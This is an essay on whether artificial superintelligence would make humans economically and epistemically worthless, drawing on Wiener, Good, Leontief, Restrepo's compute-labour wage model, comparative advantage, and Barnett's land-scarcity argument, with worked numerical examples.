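# Whether humans would become worthless after superintelligence, as workers and as sources of knowledge

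## The claim and what "worthless" can mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would be far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Some people argue that it would make humans worthless, both for their labour and for their ideas, because machines would do all valuable work and produce nearly all new knowledge. On this view, biological people would add only entropy to the world, meaning noise or waste heat. Fears about labour go back to the first electronic computers. The claim about entropy is less precise, because the word means different things in information theory and thermodynamics.

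"Worthless" can mean three things, which are easy to confuse because they share a word. A person's work would be worthless if no one would pay anything for an hour of it. Their knowledge would be worthless to an ASI if nothing they could tell it would improve its predictions or decisions. And a human being would be worthless if their suffering or death did not matter.

These questions can have different answers for the same person. A newborn earns nothing and has no expertise, yet almost everyone thinks its death would be a loss. A street musician can make a living without telling the audience anything. A patient who says where it hurts gives the doctor information that isn't in any textbook, but nobody pays the patient for it.

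Price is an unreliable measure even of usefulness. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that an abundant digital good may cost almost nothing and still bring immense benefit, while a scarce or monopolised one may be expensive and leave people worse off. Ruan also distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing valued roles. A job gives people status, social connection and bargaining power as well as money, so someone who kept their income after automation could still lose those other benefits.

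### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. A system that could keep a company's books, fight its lawsuits and, using robots, repair its roof would count. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms the best humans, including physicists at physics and novelists at writing novels, as chess programs already beat grandmasters. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) notes that writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. That definition is too narrow for questions about pay, since plumbers and nurses earn much of their wages through physical work. For questions about knowledge, ASI is the relevant case, because a machine that only matched ordinary professionals would still have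 human experts to learn from.

A wage is the price of labour, such as $30 for an hour of bookkeeping. Economists explain wages through marginal product, the extra output gained from one more unit of an input. Suppose ten bakers turn out 1,000 loaves a day, and an eleventh brings the total to 1,060. The marginal product of a baker is then 60 loaves. In a competitive market, each baker's pay tends towards what 60 loaves bring in after the cost of the flour, even though the eleven bakers average about 96 loaves each.

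High average output per worker is not evidence that anyone still needs the workers. Wassily Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) gives two examples. As tractors replaced horses on farms, the harvest per horse rose steadily, even though horses were becoming less cost-effective compared with tractors. Similarly, calls per telephone operator rise as automatic switchboards take over, and become infinite when the last operator is dismissed.

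The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages. If an economy earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, the share is 60%. If income then grows to 1,000 and wages to 100, the share falls to 10% even though wages have risen by two thirds. So labour can become a minor part of the economy without workers becoming poorer.

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value from final value. Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as a bus ticket does because of the ride. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and happiness is the usual example. One thing can have both. A friend who helps carry a sofa is useful, but she still matters when she has hurt her back and can't help. Wages measure instrumental value to a buyer, not final value.

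### The argument in five premises

The "only entropy" wording has no traceable first author. The argument below is a reconstruction of the claim in its strongest form, not any particular person's stated position.

1. Machines will do all valuable work and produce nearly all new knowledge.
2. Work that a machine can do is worth nothing when a human does it.
3. Whatever humans say is either predictable to an ASI or noise.
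4. Cheaper sources of noise exist elsewhere.
5. A being's worth is what it contributes.

The economic conclusion, that human labour will be worth nothing, follows from premises 1 and 2. The conclusion about knowledge follows from premises 3 and 4. If an ASI can predict what a person is about to say, hearing it provides no new information. If the ASI cannot predict the remark because it is random, the remark is no better than the output of a random number generator, which costs less than a person.

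Neither conclusion settles whether people matter. Concluding that they don't requires premise 5, that a being's worth is what it contributes. Someone who rejects that premise can accept everything else on the list and still hold that people after superintelligence would be unemployable and uninformative but just as important as before. Even with premise 5, the argument has a gap, because it holds only if work and knowledge are the only contributions people make. A grandfather whose visits delight his grandchildren contributes something to them that doesn't fit easily into either category.

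Two of the other premises claim more than they seem to. The natural defence of premise 2 is that nobody will pay a person ten dollars for a job that a machine does equally well for ten cents. This caps the wage at ten cents but does not show that it would fall to zero. How low it would fall depends on how scarce the machines are, which premise 2 leaves out. Premise 3 treats the predictable and the random as the only options, but a true answer to a question that the ASI has no means of settling seems to be neither. For example, an ASI might be unable to guess the name two parents have privately agreed on for their child, but the parents' answer would not be random.

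The word "entropy" has two relevant meanings. In information theory it measures how unpredictable a message is, and pure static has the most. In physics it measures disorder, which every living thing and every machine increases as it uses energy. The slogan gets its force from combining the two, implying that human talk is static and that human bodies give off heat. But data centres give off heat too, so the physical sense alone cannot show that humans are the wasteful ones. That would require showing that people use more energy for what they achieve, and judging what they achieve raises the questions about work and knowledge again. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew nearly the opposite moral from the physics. In *Progress and Entropy*, Wiener conceded that the universe as a whole may run down, but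 said that the world that concerns us passes through stages in which organisation and information build up.

By December 2026, premise 1 was partly true. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, wrote most of the leading laboratories' code, and had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Their results were mixed across a wider range of paid work, and they still fell short of human professionals on many freelance projects. AGI would have to match people on those projects and on physical work.

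Parts of the argument, or at least claims close to them, have named advocates. The announcement of Emad Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* contains a blunt version of the economic part: "Human thought is devalued. Cognitive labour becomes a liability." A liability is worse than worthless, since its owner would pay to be rid of it. This claim goes beyond premise 2 and would need a separate argument that human involvement makes the machines' work worse.

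Premise 5 resembles an argument in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, a magazine essay that starts from two posts by Elon Musk. In 2014 and again in 2025, Musk compared humanity to a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then goes idle. The essay defines the meaning of life as its purpose, which is what life was made for and "in fact contributes" to the universe. Building superintelligence could then be the meaning of human life, and the essay suggests there is some comfort in this, as there may be for immigrants in preparing a future for their children. It also reports a difficulty raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know their purpose, but most would still refuse to call it the meaning of their lives. The example concerns meaning, but it also raises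 a problem for premise 5, because serving a purpose well, even a large one, does not seem to be what people mean when they say that a life matters.

### Wiener, Good and Leontief

Norbert Wiener raised the economic worry in *Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no American pick-and-shovel labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the new machines to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the machinery of the previous century. But once the change was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

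That last phrase sounds like a wage of zero, but the steam shovel example supports only a weaker claim, that the wage would be too low to live on. Wiener also exempted the most skilled workers, but an ASI would displace them too. He did not judge people's worth by what they could sell. He wanted a society based on human values "other than buying or selling", which he expected to take a good deal of planning and struggle. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that the American habit of valuing a thing by its price on the open market was not a universal basis of human values. He noted that it agreed neither with the Church, which seeks the salvation of the soul, nor with Marxism, which judges a society by its ideals of human well-being.

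The statistician I. J. Good extended the worry from routine work to science. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) predicts that once a machine can design a better one, an "explosion" will follow, people will hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody will need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to take on the hardest scientific problems, so that "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He also expected cheap robots, designed by the main machines, to cause unemployment, and guessed that all this would arrive in 1978.

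An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay contains an early objection to premise 3. The editor suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they get clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one today, but the objection does not depend on it. In the next essay of the same volume, Oliver Selfridge joked that being unemployed is a harder job than most and should be paid accordingly. He added that if the pay were high enough, people would gladly give up half of it to have a job. His joke already relies on the distinction Ruan makes between paid tasks and valued roles.

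The best-known sentence is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good concludes that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote the sentence often leave out that condition. The word "need" means that people would no longer have to invent anything, which leaves open whether a human idea could still add something to what the machines knew. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to answer that question.

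Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, made the comparison that later writers repeat most. He predicted that the role of people as the most important factor in production would shrink, as the role of horses in farming had shrunk until tractors replaced them all. In a newsletter piece of the same year, which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes at length, he explained that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats, the equivalent of a pay cut. The farmer got rid of the horses, and this caused no political trouble, "since horses don't vote". Leontief had already made voting the crucial difference between people and horses in 1979. He wrote that human beings "can reason" and, in a democracy, can vote, so they could choose shorter working hours and policies to keep up family incomes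 where the market would not deliver either.

Leontief thought the problem was distribution. In a 1982 essay he imagined humanity back in Paradise, with every good provided and no work to do. Nobody would earn a wage, so until someone devised a new income policy, "everyone would starve in Paradise". His more hopeful example was a prosperous Iowa farm. Over fifty years of mechanisation, the family's wage income, calculated at the going hourly rate, had perhaps fallen, but the family lived far better because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that the example leaves out the other farmers, roughly nine in ten of whom had to find different work as agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those decades.

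On the whole, displaced workers did find new jobs. According to the same post, the steadily rising unemployment that Leontief feared had not appeared by 2016, though income inequality had grown. This is evidence against his timing, and against assuming that better machines will leave people without work. It is weaker evidence against premise 1, because displaced farmers moved into jobs that machines could not yet do, and premise 1 describes a world in which no such jobs remain.

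## What human work would be paid if machines could do all of it

The farmers whom tractors displaced found other work that machines could not yet do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn if no such work were left. He argues that wages would stay above zero, because the computing power that could replace a worker would always have other uses, but that they would shrink to almost nothing as a share of total income.

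### Work as labour plus compute

Restrepo divides the economy into types of work, such as growing food or answering customers' calls. People can do each type and so can computers, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the human labour used in this type of work, Q is the compute used in it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Suppose a machine needs 5 units of compute to check as many invoices as one clerk. Ten clerks and 100 units of compute then do the work of 10 + 100/5 = 30 clerks.

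The model assumes that AGI exists, meaning that α is finite for every type of work because somebody has found a way to do it with enough compute. It also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Knowing how to automate a judge's work therefore does not mean that doing so is the best use of the compute available. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as well as calculation in Q, and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the job needs. He also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, which is doubtful where customers specifically want a human.

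Total output depends on the amount of each type of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Markets are competitive, and workers and compute each earn their marginal product.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit too. Restrepo suggests as examples feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount and the value of one more unit stay bounded. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and, perhaps, academic economics. He calls the lists illustrative because the boundary depends on what people in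 the future want.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the chapter in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They compare a bottleneck to peanut butter in a sandwich that also needs jelly, since more jelly alone doesn't make more sandwiches. Butter and margarine are different because they can replace each other, so more of either means more to spread. Fradkin adds that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented the chapter disliked the word "bottleneck". They used it for a small step in a present-day process that still needs a person, such as giving the AI a bank account number. In the chapter, it means something the whole economy needs to keep growing, whether people or machines provide it.

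Restrepo proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. To illustrate why, we can invent a small economy with 100 workers and two types of work, office work and repairs. Output is the square root of the product of office work and repairs, so both are bottlenecks. Replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in the office and 4 in repairs.

At first, all the compute is used for office work and people do the repairs. As compute grows, office work expands while repairs stay at 100, so an extra repair adds more to output and an extra unit of office compute adds less. When the economy has 400 units of compute, one more repair adds 1 to output and one more unit of office compute adds ¼. A repair takes 4 units of compute, so compute is then equally useful for either job. Beyond that point, its owners earn more by using some of it for repairs. People will still do repairs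 if that is where their comparative advantage lies, but machines will do them too.

The general proof has the same logic. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, its value would keep rising until replacing them was worth the compute. Supplementary work is different because its value has a ceiling, which may be too low to ever justify the compute needed to automate it.

### The wage

Before machines do any repairs, output in the example is √(Q × L), where Q is now all the compute and L all the workers. Because the two are multiplied, more compute makes every worker more productive. Raising compute from 100 to 400 doubles the wage from ½ to 1.

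Once machines can do both jobs, a repair worker is equivalent to 4 units of compute. The economy in effect has Q + 4L units of compute, and output is highest when they are split equally between the office and repairs. Output is then (Q + 4L)/4, or Q/4 + L. Compute and labor are now added instead of multiplied, so each worker adds 1 to output however much compute there is. With 40,000 units of compute, output is 10,100, and the 100 workers account for 100 of it.

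When people compete with machines in the work where they are hardest to replace, Restrepo's general formula for the wage is

wage = A × α

Here A is the output gained from one more unit of compute, and α is the compute needed for the most compute-intensive work the person can do. A worker earns the value of the compute that employing them saves. In the example, the wage is ¼ × 4 = 1.

People in supplementary work earn less than that ceiling. Suppose that replacing a harpist for an hour would take compute that could otherwise produce $40 of other goods, and that listeners value another hour of the harp at $25. No one would use a machine, and the harpist would earn about $25. If the hour became worth more than $40, machines would start playing. Harp playing could therefore remain entirely human, but it could not pay more than about $40 an hour.

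The formula also bears on premise 2 of the argument for worthlessness, the claim that work a machine can do is worth nothing when a human does it. In this model, cheaper AI need not push wages towards zero. If better software halved the compute needed for every type of work, each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would buy the same amount as before. The wage depends on how hard people are to replace in their best work compared with everything else machines do. If the compute needed for repairs alone fell to the level needed for office work, the wage in the example would fall from 1 to ½. It would not fall further if repairs came to need even less compute, because people would move to office work.

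That conclusion depends on compute and labour being the only scarce inputs. Land, for instance, doesn't get cheaper when software improves.

### How small labour's share could become

Since people count as a certain amount of compute, their share of income cannot exceed human compute as a fraction of the total:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Restrepo estimates these amounts from the brain's computing power, which he puts at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. (Elsewhere in the chapter the lower figure is 10¹⁶.) The total for about 8 billion people is 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷. He gives roughly 10²¹ for today's machines and cites a projection of 10⁵⁴ for the distant future, when labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

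When machine compute is 10²¹, the bound is above 99.9%, so it rules out almost nothing. It falls to one half when machine compute equals human compute, which would take about 13 doublings of machine compute with the low estimate of the brain's compute and 23 with the high one.

Restrepo's figure of 10²¹ is out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an estimate for July 2026, by the research institute Epoch AI, that the largest data centres had capacity equivalent to about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them per second. The world total is then about 9 × 10²² operations per second, some 90 times Restrepo's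 figure, though part of the gap may come from counting 8-bit operations, which are low-precision.

The total of 44 million may also be a little high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 20 million would grow to about 36 million by July. Using 36 million instead of 44 million adds only about a third of a doubling.

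New capacity has been growing more slowly than the total did over that period. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The table uses doubling times of seven and nine months.

| | Low brain estimate | High brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per person | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
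| Operations per second, 8 billion people | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| Doublings until machines match people, from 10²¹ | 13 | 23 |
| Doublings until machines match people, from 9 × 10²² | 6½ | 16½ |
| Time from mid-2026, if growth continues | 4–5 years | 10–12 years |

These dates are not forecasts of the labour share. The bound applies only after machines have taken over all bottleneck work, which they had not done by late 2026. The brain's operations are also only a stand-in for α, the compute an AI system would need to do a person's job. That compute could be far more or far less than a brain uses.

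Some office work may pay less than estimates of the brain's computing power imply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running on cheap models. By a low estimate of the brain's computing power, the chips of mid-2026 match only about 90 million people. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because an agent on a cheap model can't do everything a person can, but the gap suggests that brain estimates could make people look harder to replace than they are.

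The brain figures are even less informative about the wage. A brain would be equivalent to between 0.5 and 500 H100s. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, the ceiling on a person's hourly wage would be between $1 and $1,000.

### A smaller share of a larger income

The average wage is the labour share of output multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls, as it has in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, note that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and argue that the fall helped wages. Automation reduces workers' share of output but increases output, and for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some particular labour share. When the share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

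Autor and Kausik studied twelve industrialised countries, using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 onwards. They estimated that the labour share was above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve, so a smaller share would raise wages, least in Italy and most in Denmark. For the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attributed 15.7% of American wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimated held wage growth back by about 6%.

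American wages rose while labour's share of income fell, but how much the falling share contributed to the rise is much less certain. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and say that if the share fell because firms had gained market power, that would lower wages directly. Their formula also contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could even reverse its sign. Evidence from an economy where labour's share is around 60% is also a poor guide to one where it is close to zero. In their model too, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero if capital per worker is held fixed. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because compute per worker grows without limit.

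Wages level off in the basic version of that model, but Restrepo also considers a version in which AGI does science and the resulting technology makes all work more productive, including human work. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. His equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grew by 10% a year and β were 2, wages would grow by about 5% a year and output by about 15%. Workers would keep getting richer while their share of income fell toward zero. The chapter's remark that supplementary work may offer "continuity but not rising wages" therefore fits the basic version better than this one.

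### A smooth or a jagged transition

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. Restrepo analyzes both extremes for an economy in which all work is a bottleneck.

If compute is scarce, people will know how to automate a job before it is worth doing. Machines then take over each group's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute. A group's pay may dip while its members move out of a task, but it never changes suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

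If algorithms are the constraint, plenty of compute is already available, so machines take over a task as soon as someone finds a method that works. Wages can then jump up or down, but a group's wages always fall when it loses the last task that only it could do. Until then, its members may have been earning a great deal because only they could do something everyone needed.

The economy of office work and repairs can follow either path:

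| Units of compute | Work machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | Office work | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 40,000 | Office work | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 40,000 | Office work and repairs | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

If the method for automating repairs is available from the start, machines begin to use it at 400 units of compute, and the wage rises to 1 and stays there. If the method arrives only at 40,000 units, the wage has climbed to 10 by then, and it falls by 90% on the day that output quintuples. Both paths lead to the same outcome, but workers on the second earn much more before losing that income.

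There is some evidence for each path in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the jagged path, and points to workers building data centres, who earn about 32% more than those on other construction projects. That fits the model's temporary premium for work machines cannot yet do, though any building boom would have a similar effect. As evidence for the other path, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth at about tenfold a year for demand and three- to fourfold for supply. So compute is scarce for the tasks that AI can do, while many other tasks still have no method that works. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response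 to Restrepo's chapter, expect the constraint to vary from task to task in this way.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot be lower after AGI than before it. In the proof, a small but representative group of workers leaves for a "no-AGI zone", where they produce things exactly as people did before AGI.

1. With constant returns to scale, a small group produces as much per person as the whole pre-AGI economy did. Each worker in the zone therefore produces the old average wage.
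2. When they leave, the AGI economy loses their marginal product, which is the new average wage.
3. Competitive markets already arrange production so that no rearrangement can raise total output. The move therefore cannot gain more than it loses.
4. So the new average wage is at least as high as the old one.

In the example, workers without machines produce 0.5 each and those in the AGI economy earn 1, so nobody would gain by leaving.

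The result applies to the total, so some workers may still lose. It also assumes that markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, and compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo says the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for another scarce input, such as land. He adds that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That would help people who own some of those resources.

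Another limitation is that "before AGI" in the proof means an economy with no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it is unclear whether workers would benefit from going from there to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

The example shows that this objection is correct. In the table's third row, where machines do only office work, workers earn 10. Full automation cuts this to 1, which is still twice what they would earn with no machines, so the theorem holds even though they earn 90% less than before. They also could not leave and recreate the economy they had lost, because each worker would need 400 units of compute to produce the same 20 units of output. Renting that compute used to cost 10 and now costs 100, because it has become so much more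 useful elsewhere. The no-AGI zone protects people from being worse off than their ancestors without computers, but most people worried about their jobs are comparing their future pay with what they earn now.

### Limits to compute and to constant returns

The model assumes that compute grows without anyone having to decide to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues think this assumption hides some of the most important questions. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms also have limits. If both kinds of progress slowed, more computing power would require proportionally more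 spending, and the economy might settle at a point where compute stopped growing, in which case labour's share of income would not fall to zero.

Data from 2026 only partly support this worry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, with no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown since then. Counting raw operations also understates progress. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew only 2.6-fold.

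Whether people keep being paid for this work also depends on the cost of automating it. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A long delay in automation is possible, but it looks less likely than it did when Thompson and colleagues wrote.

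The assumption of constant returns may matter more in the long run. Growth might depend on something that neither people nor computers can make, such as rare earth minerals. Thompson and colleagues also point out that output in the model includes what consumers value, so doubling all inputs might double production without doubling what people get out of it. People may have enough of some goods, and they want others mainly because their neighbours don't have them. As incomes rise, spending shifts towards services such as healthcare, education and entertainment. If people prefer to get these services from other people, wages could be higher than the model predicts.

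Thompson and colleagues argue, however, that growth could stop depending on human labour even without AGI in Restrepo's strict sense. Machines would only have to do enough types of work for output to grow without limit, and could leave the rest undone. A few jobs that were not automated would therefore not keep labour's share of income from collapsing.

Benzell and Fradkin doubt that results about an infinite future are much use for predicting the next hundred years. Benzell thought there was an over 90% chance that labour's share of income would fall very far within a century of AGI, to somewhere between 5% and 20%, and an under 10% chance that it would fall below 1%. He also worried that machines would use up resources that people need in order to work. Even so, he put the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are now at 70%, and raised it to 71% after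 discussing the chapter.

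## Why a positive wage may still be too low to live on

A subsistence wage is the lowest wage a person can survive on. Wages in Restrepo's model stay above zero, but ten cents an hour is also above zero, and nobody could live on that. Whether people could still earn a living depends largely on land, which his basic model leaves out.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can translate one page or give one haircut, while a machine can translate 100 pages or give ten haircuts. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could translate ten pages, but the person could translate only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in haircuts, even though the machine is ten times as fast at them.

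Suppose both work for ten hours. Working alone, each splits the time evenly between the two jobs. If they trade, the person only cuts hair and sells five haircuts to the machine's owner at five pages per haircut.

| | Pages | Haircuts |
|---|---|---|
| Person, alone | 5 | 5 |
| Machine's owner, alone | 500 | 50 |
| Person, after trading | 25 | 5 |
| Machine's owner, after trading | 525 | 50 |

Everyone has as many haircuts as before, and there are 45 more pages to share. The theorem guarantees that if two parties give up different amounts of one good to make another, they can trade at a rate that leaves both with more than they could have made alone. Here, any rate between one and ten pages per haircut would work.

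The theorem does not guarantee any particular wage. If machines are so plentiful that a page of translation costs one cent, a machine haircut costs ten cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for one. The person still earns more by cutting hair than by translating, which would bring in only a cent an hour, but neither job pays enough to buy lunch.

People could refuse to trade and grow their own food only if they had land. Someone without land could be no worse off trading than they would be alone and still not have enough to eat.

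### Tabarrok's argument that labour keeps its value

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that something like AGI has already happened. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport added tens or hundreds of millions of people to each worker's labour market. Many of them were better than the average worker at every conceivable task, yet the incomes of low-skilled workers rose a great deal. Tabarrok attributes this to the limited time of skilled people. A professor can't teach while working on an assembly line, so the factory hires someone else. Tabarrok expects that AGIs would also face limits and so leave some work to people.

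Tabarrok adds that labour has received 50–60% of income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, which left customers more to spend on other things. It also gave workers better tools and created new tasks. He attributes the recent fall in labour's share to statistics that miss benefits such as employer healthcare, but Autor and Kausik treat the American decline as real. Either way, his evidence comes from a period when some essential work always still required people.

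The comparison with professors also has a weakness, because raising and training another professor takes decades, while another copy of a program needs only a computer to run on. Readers who commented on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that AGI could displace people without being free, as long as it was easy to multiply and cheaper than keeping a human alive. In a later essay, Tabarrok conceded that the growth of technology and capital had contributed more than comparative advantage to the prosperity of low-skilled workers.

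Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people any essential job either. Restrepo notes that David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, predicts only that at least one country will specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the price. Similarly, if a town wants 1,000 haircuts a day and its only barber can do ten, machines will do the other 990, and the barber will have to match their price.

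Growth makes full specialisation even less likely. If the number of machines grew but they all kept translating, the town would have more and more translated pages but still only ten haircuts a day. Some machines would soon switch to cutting hair, unless haircuts were supplementary work.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett accepts that people could always find something to do. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he argued that their wages could nevertheless fall below subsistence. His argument rests on five assumptions:

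1. AGI can do every job, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later.
2. The number of machine workers can grow much faster than the human population.
3. Production needs some things that investment cannot multiply, such as land.
4. Technological progress eventually becomes too slow to make up for their scarcity.
5. A machine worker costs less to run than a person costs to keep alive.

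The first is close to the definition of AGI, and the second fits the recent growth of compute. Machines might also multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need, which could push wages down sooner. But people and machines can build more of those, so a lasting fall in wages has to come from a shortage of things they can't build.

For the fourth assumption, Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow at some point. The calculation gives little indication of when, because the same growth would multiply productivity by only 2.7 over a century. Barnett thinks the limits are a long way off and that wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives.

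Under the fifth assumption, wages could stay below what a human needs to live. Before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population had to share scarce farmland, and wages fell towards subsistence. They could not stay lower for long, because workers would starve and the survivors would become harder to replace. Machines can keep working for pay too low to feed a human. Barnett thinks they would be cheaper than human workers even if their hardware used as much energy as a brain, because they would not get tired or lose concentration.

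He guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are personal estimates that did not come from a model, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

### A thousandfold increase in workers

A small economy shows how fixed land can lower wages. Suppose that

output = T^0.3 × (L + M)^0.7

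where T is land, L is human labour and M is machine labour, with one unit of M doing the work of one person. Landowners receive 30% of income, and workers, whether human or machine, receive 70%. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

wage = 0.7 × (T / (L + M))^0.3

With technology held constant, the wage depends only on how much land there is per worker. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, the wage is divided by 1,000^0.3, which is about 8. Starting with 100 people and 100 plots of land, the economy changes as follows:

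| | No machines | 99,900 machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 12,589 |
| Wage per person | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Total human wages | 70 | 8.8 |
| Rent per plot | 0.30 | 37.8 |
| Total rent | 30 | 3,777 |
| Machine owners' income | 0 | 8,804 |

Although output is 126 times higher, each person earns an eighth of what they did. Measured in land, the wage falls roughly a thousandfold, from enough to rent 2⅓ plots to enough to rent about one four-hundredth of a plot. Growing food takes land, so a wage that still bought plenty of software might not buy enough to eat. Farming methods that needed much less land would make the shortfall smaller.

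Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall also fails in this example. In the proof, a few workers move to a no-AGI zone and produce as much as they did before. Here, each worker would need a plot of land to do that. The worker would produce 1 unit of output on it, but the rest of the economy would lose 37.8 units by giving up the plot and another 0.088 by losing the worker. The move would lower total output, so it would not happen in an efficient market, and the wage can fall below its old level.

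Workers could not do better by renting land either. At the new rent, someone in the zone would profit most by renting a thousandth of a plot. After paying the rent, they would keep 0.088, exactly the wage they had given up.

Landowners do very well. Human wages and rent together rise from 100 to about 3,786, as Restrepo predicts when some other resource is scarce. Someone who owned one plot would lose 0.61 in wages but gain 37.5 in rent, while someone who owned no land would only lose the wages.

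### How much land matters

The fall to an eighth depends heavily on the assumption that land receives 30% of income. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell notes that natural resources currently receive a fairly small share, so this pressure on wages looks weak near present conditions. If land's share were 5%, the same thousandfold increase would lower wages by only 29%. But Barnett's long-run scenario is far from present conditions, and if the economy had few substitutes for land, land's share would rise as it became scarcer.

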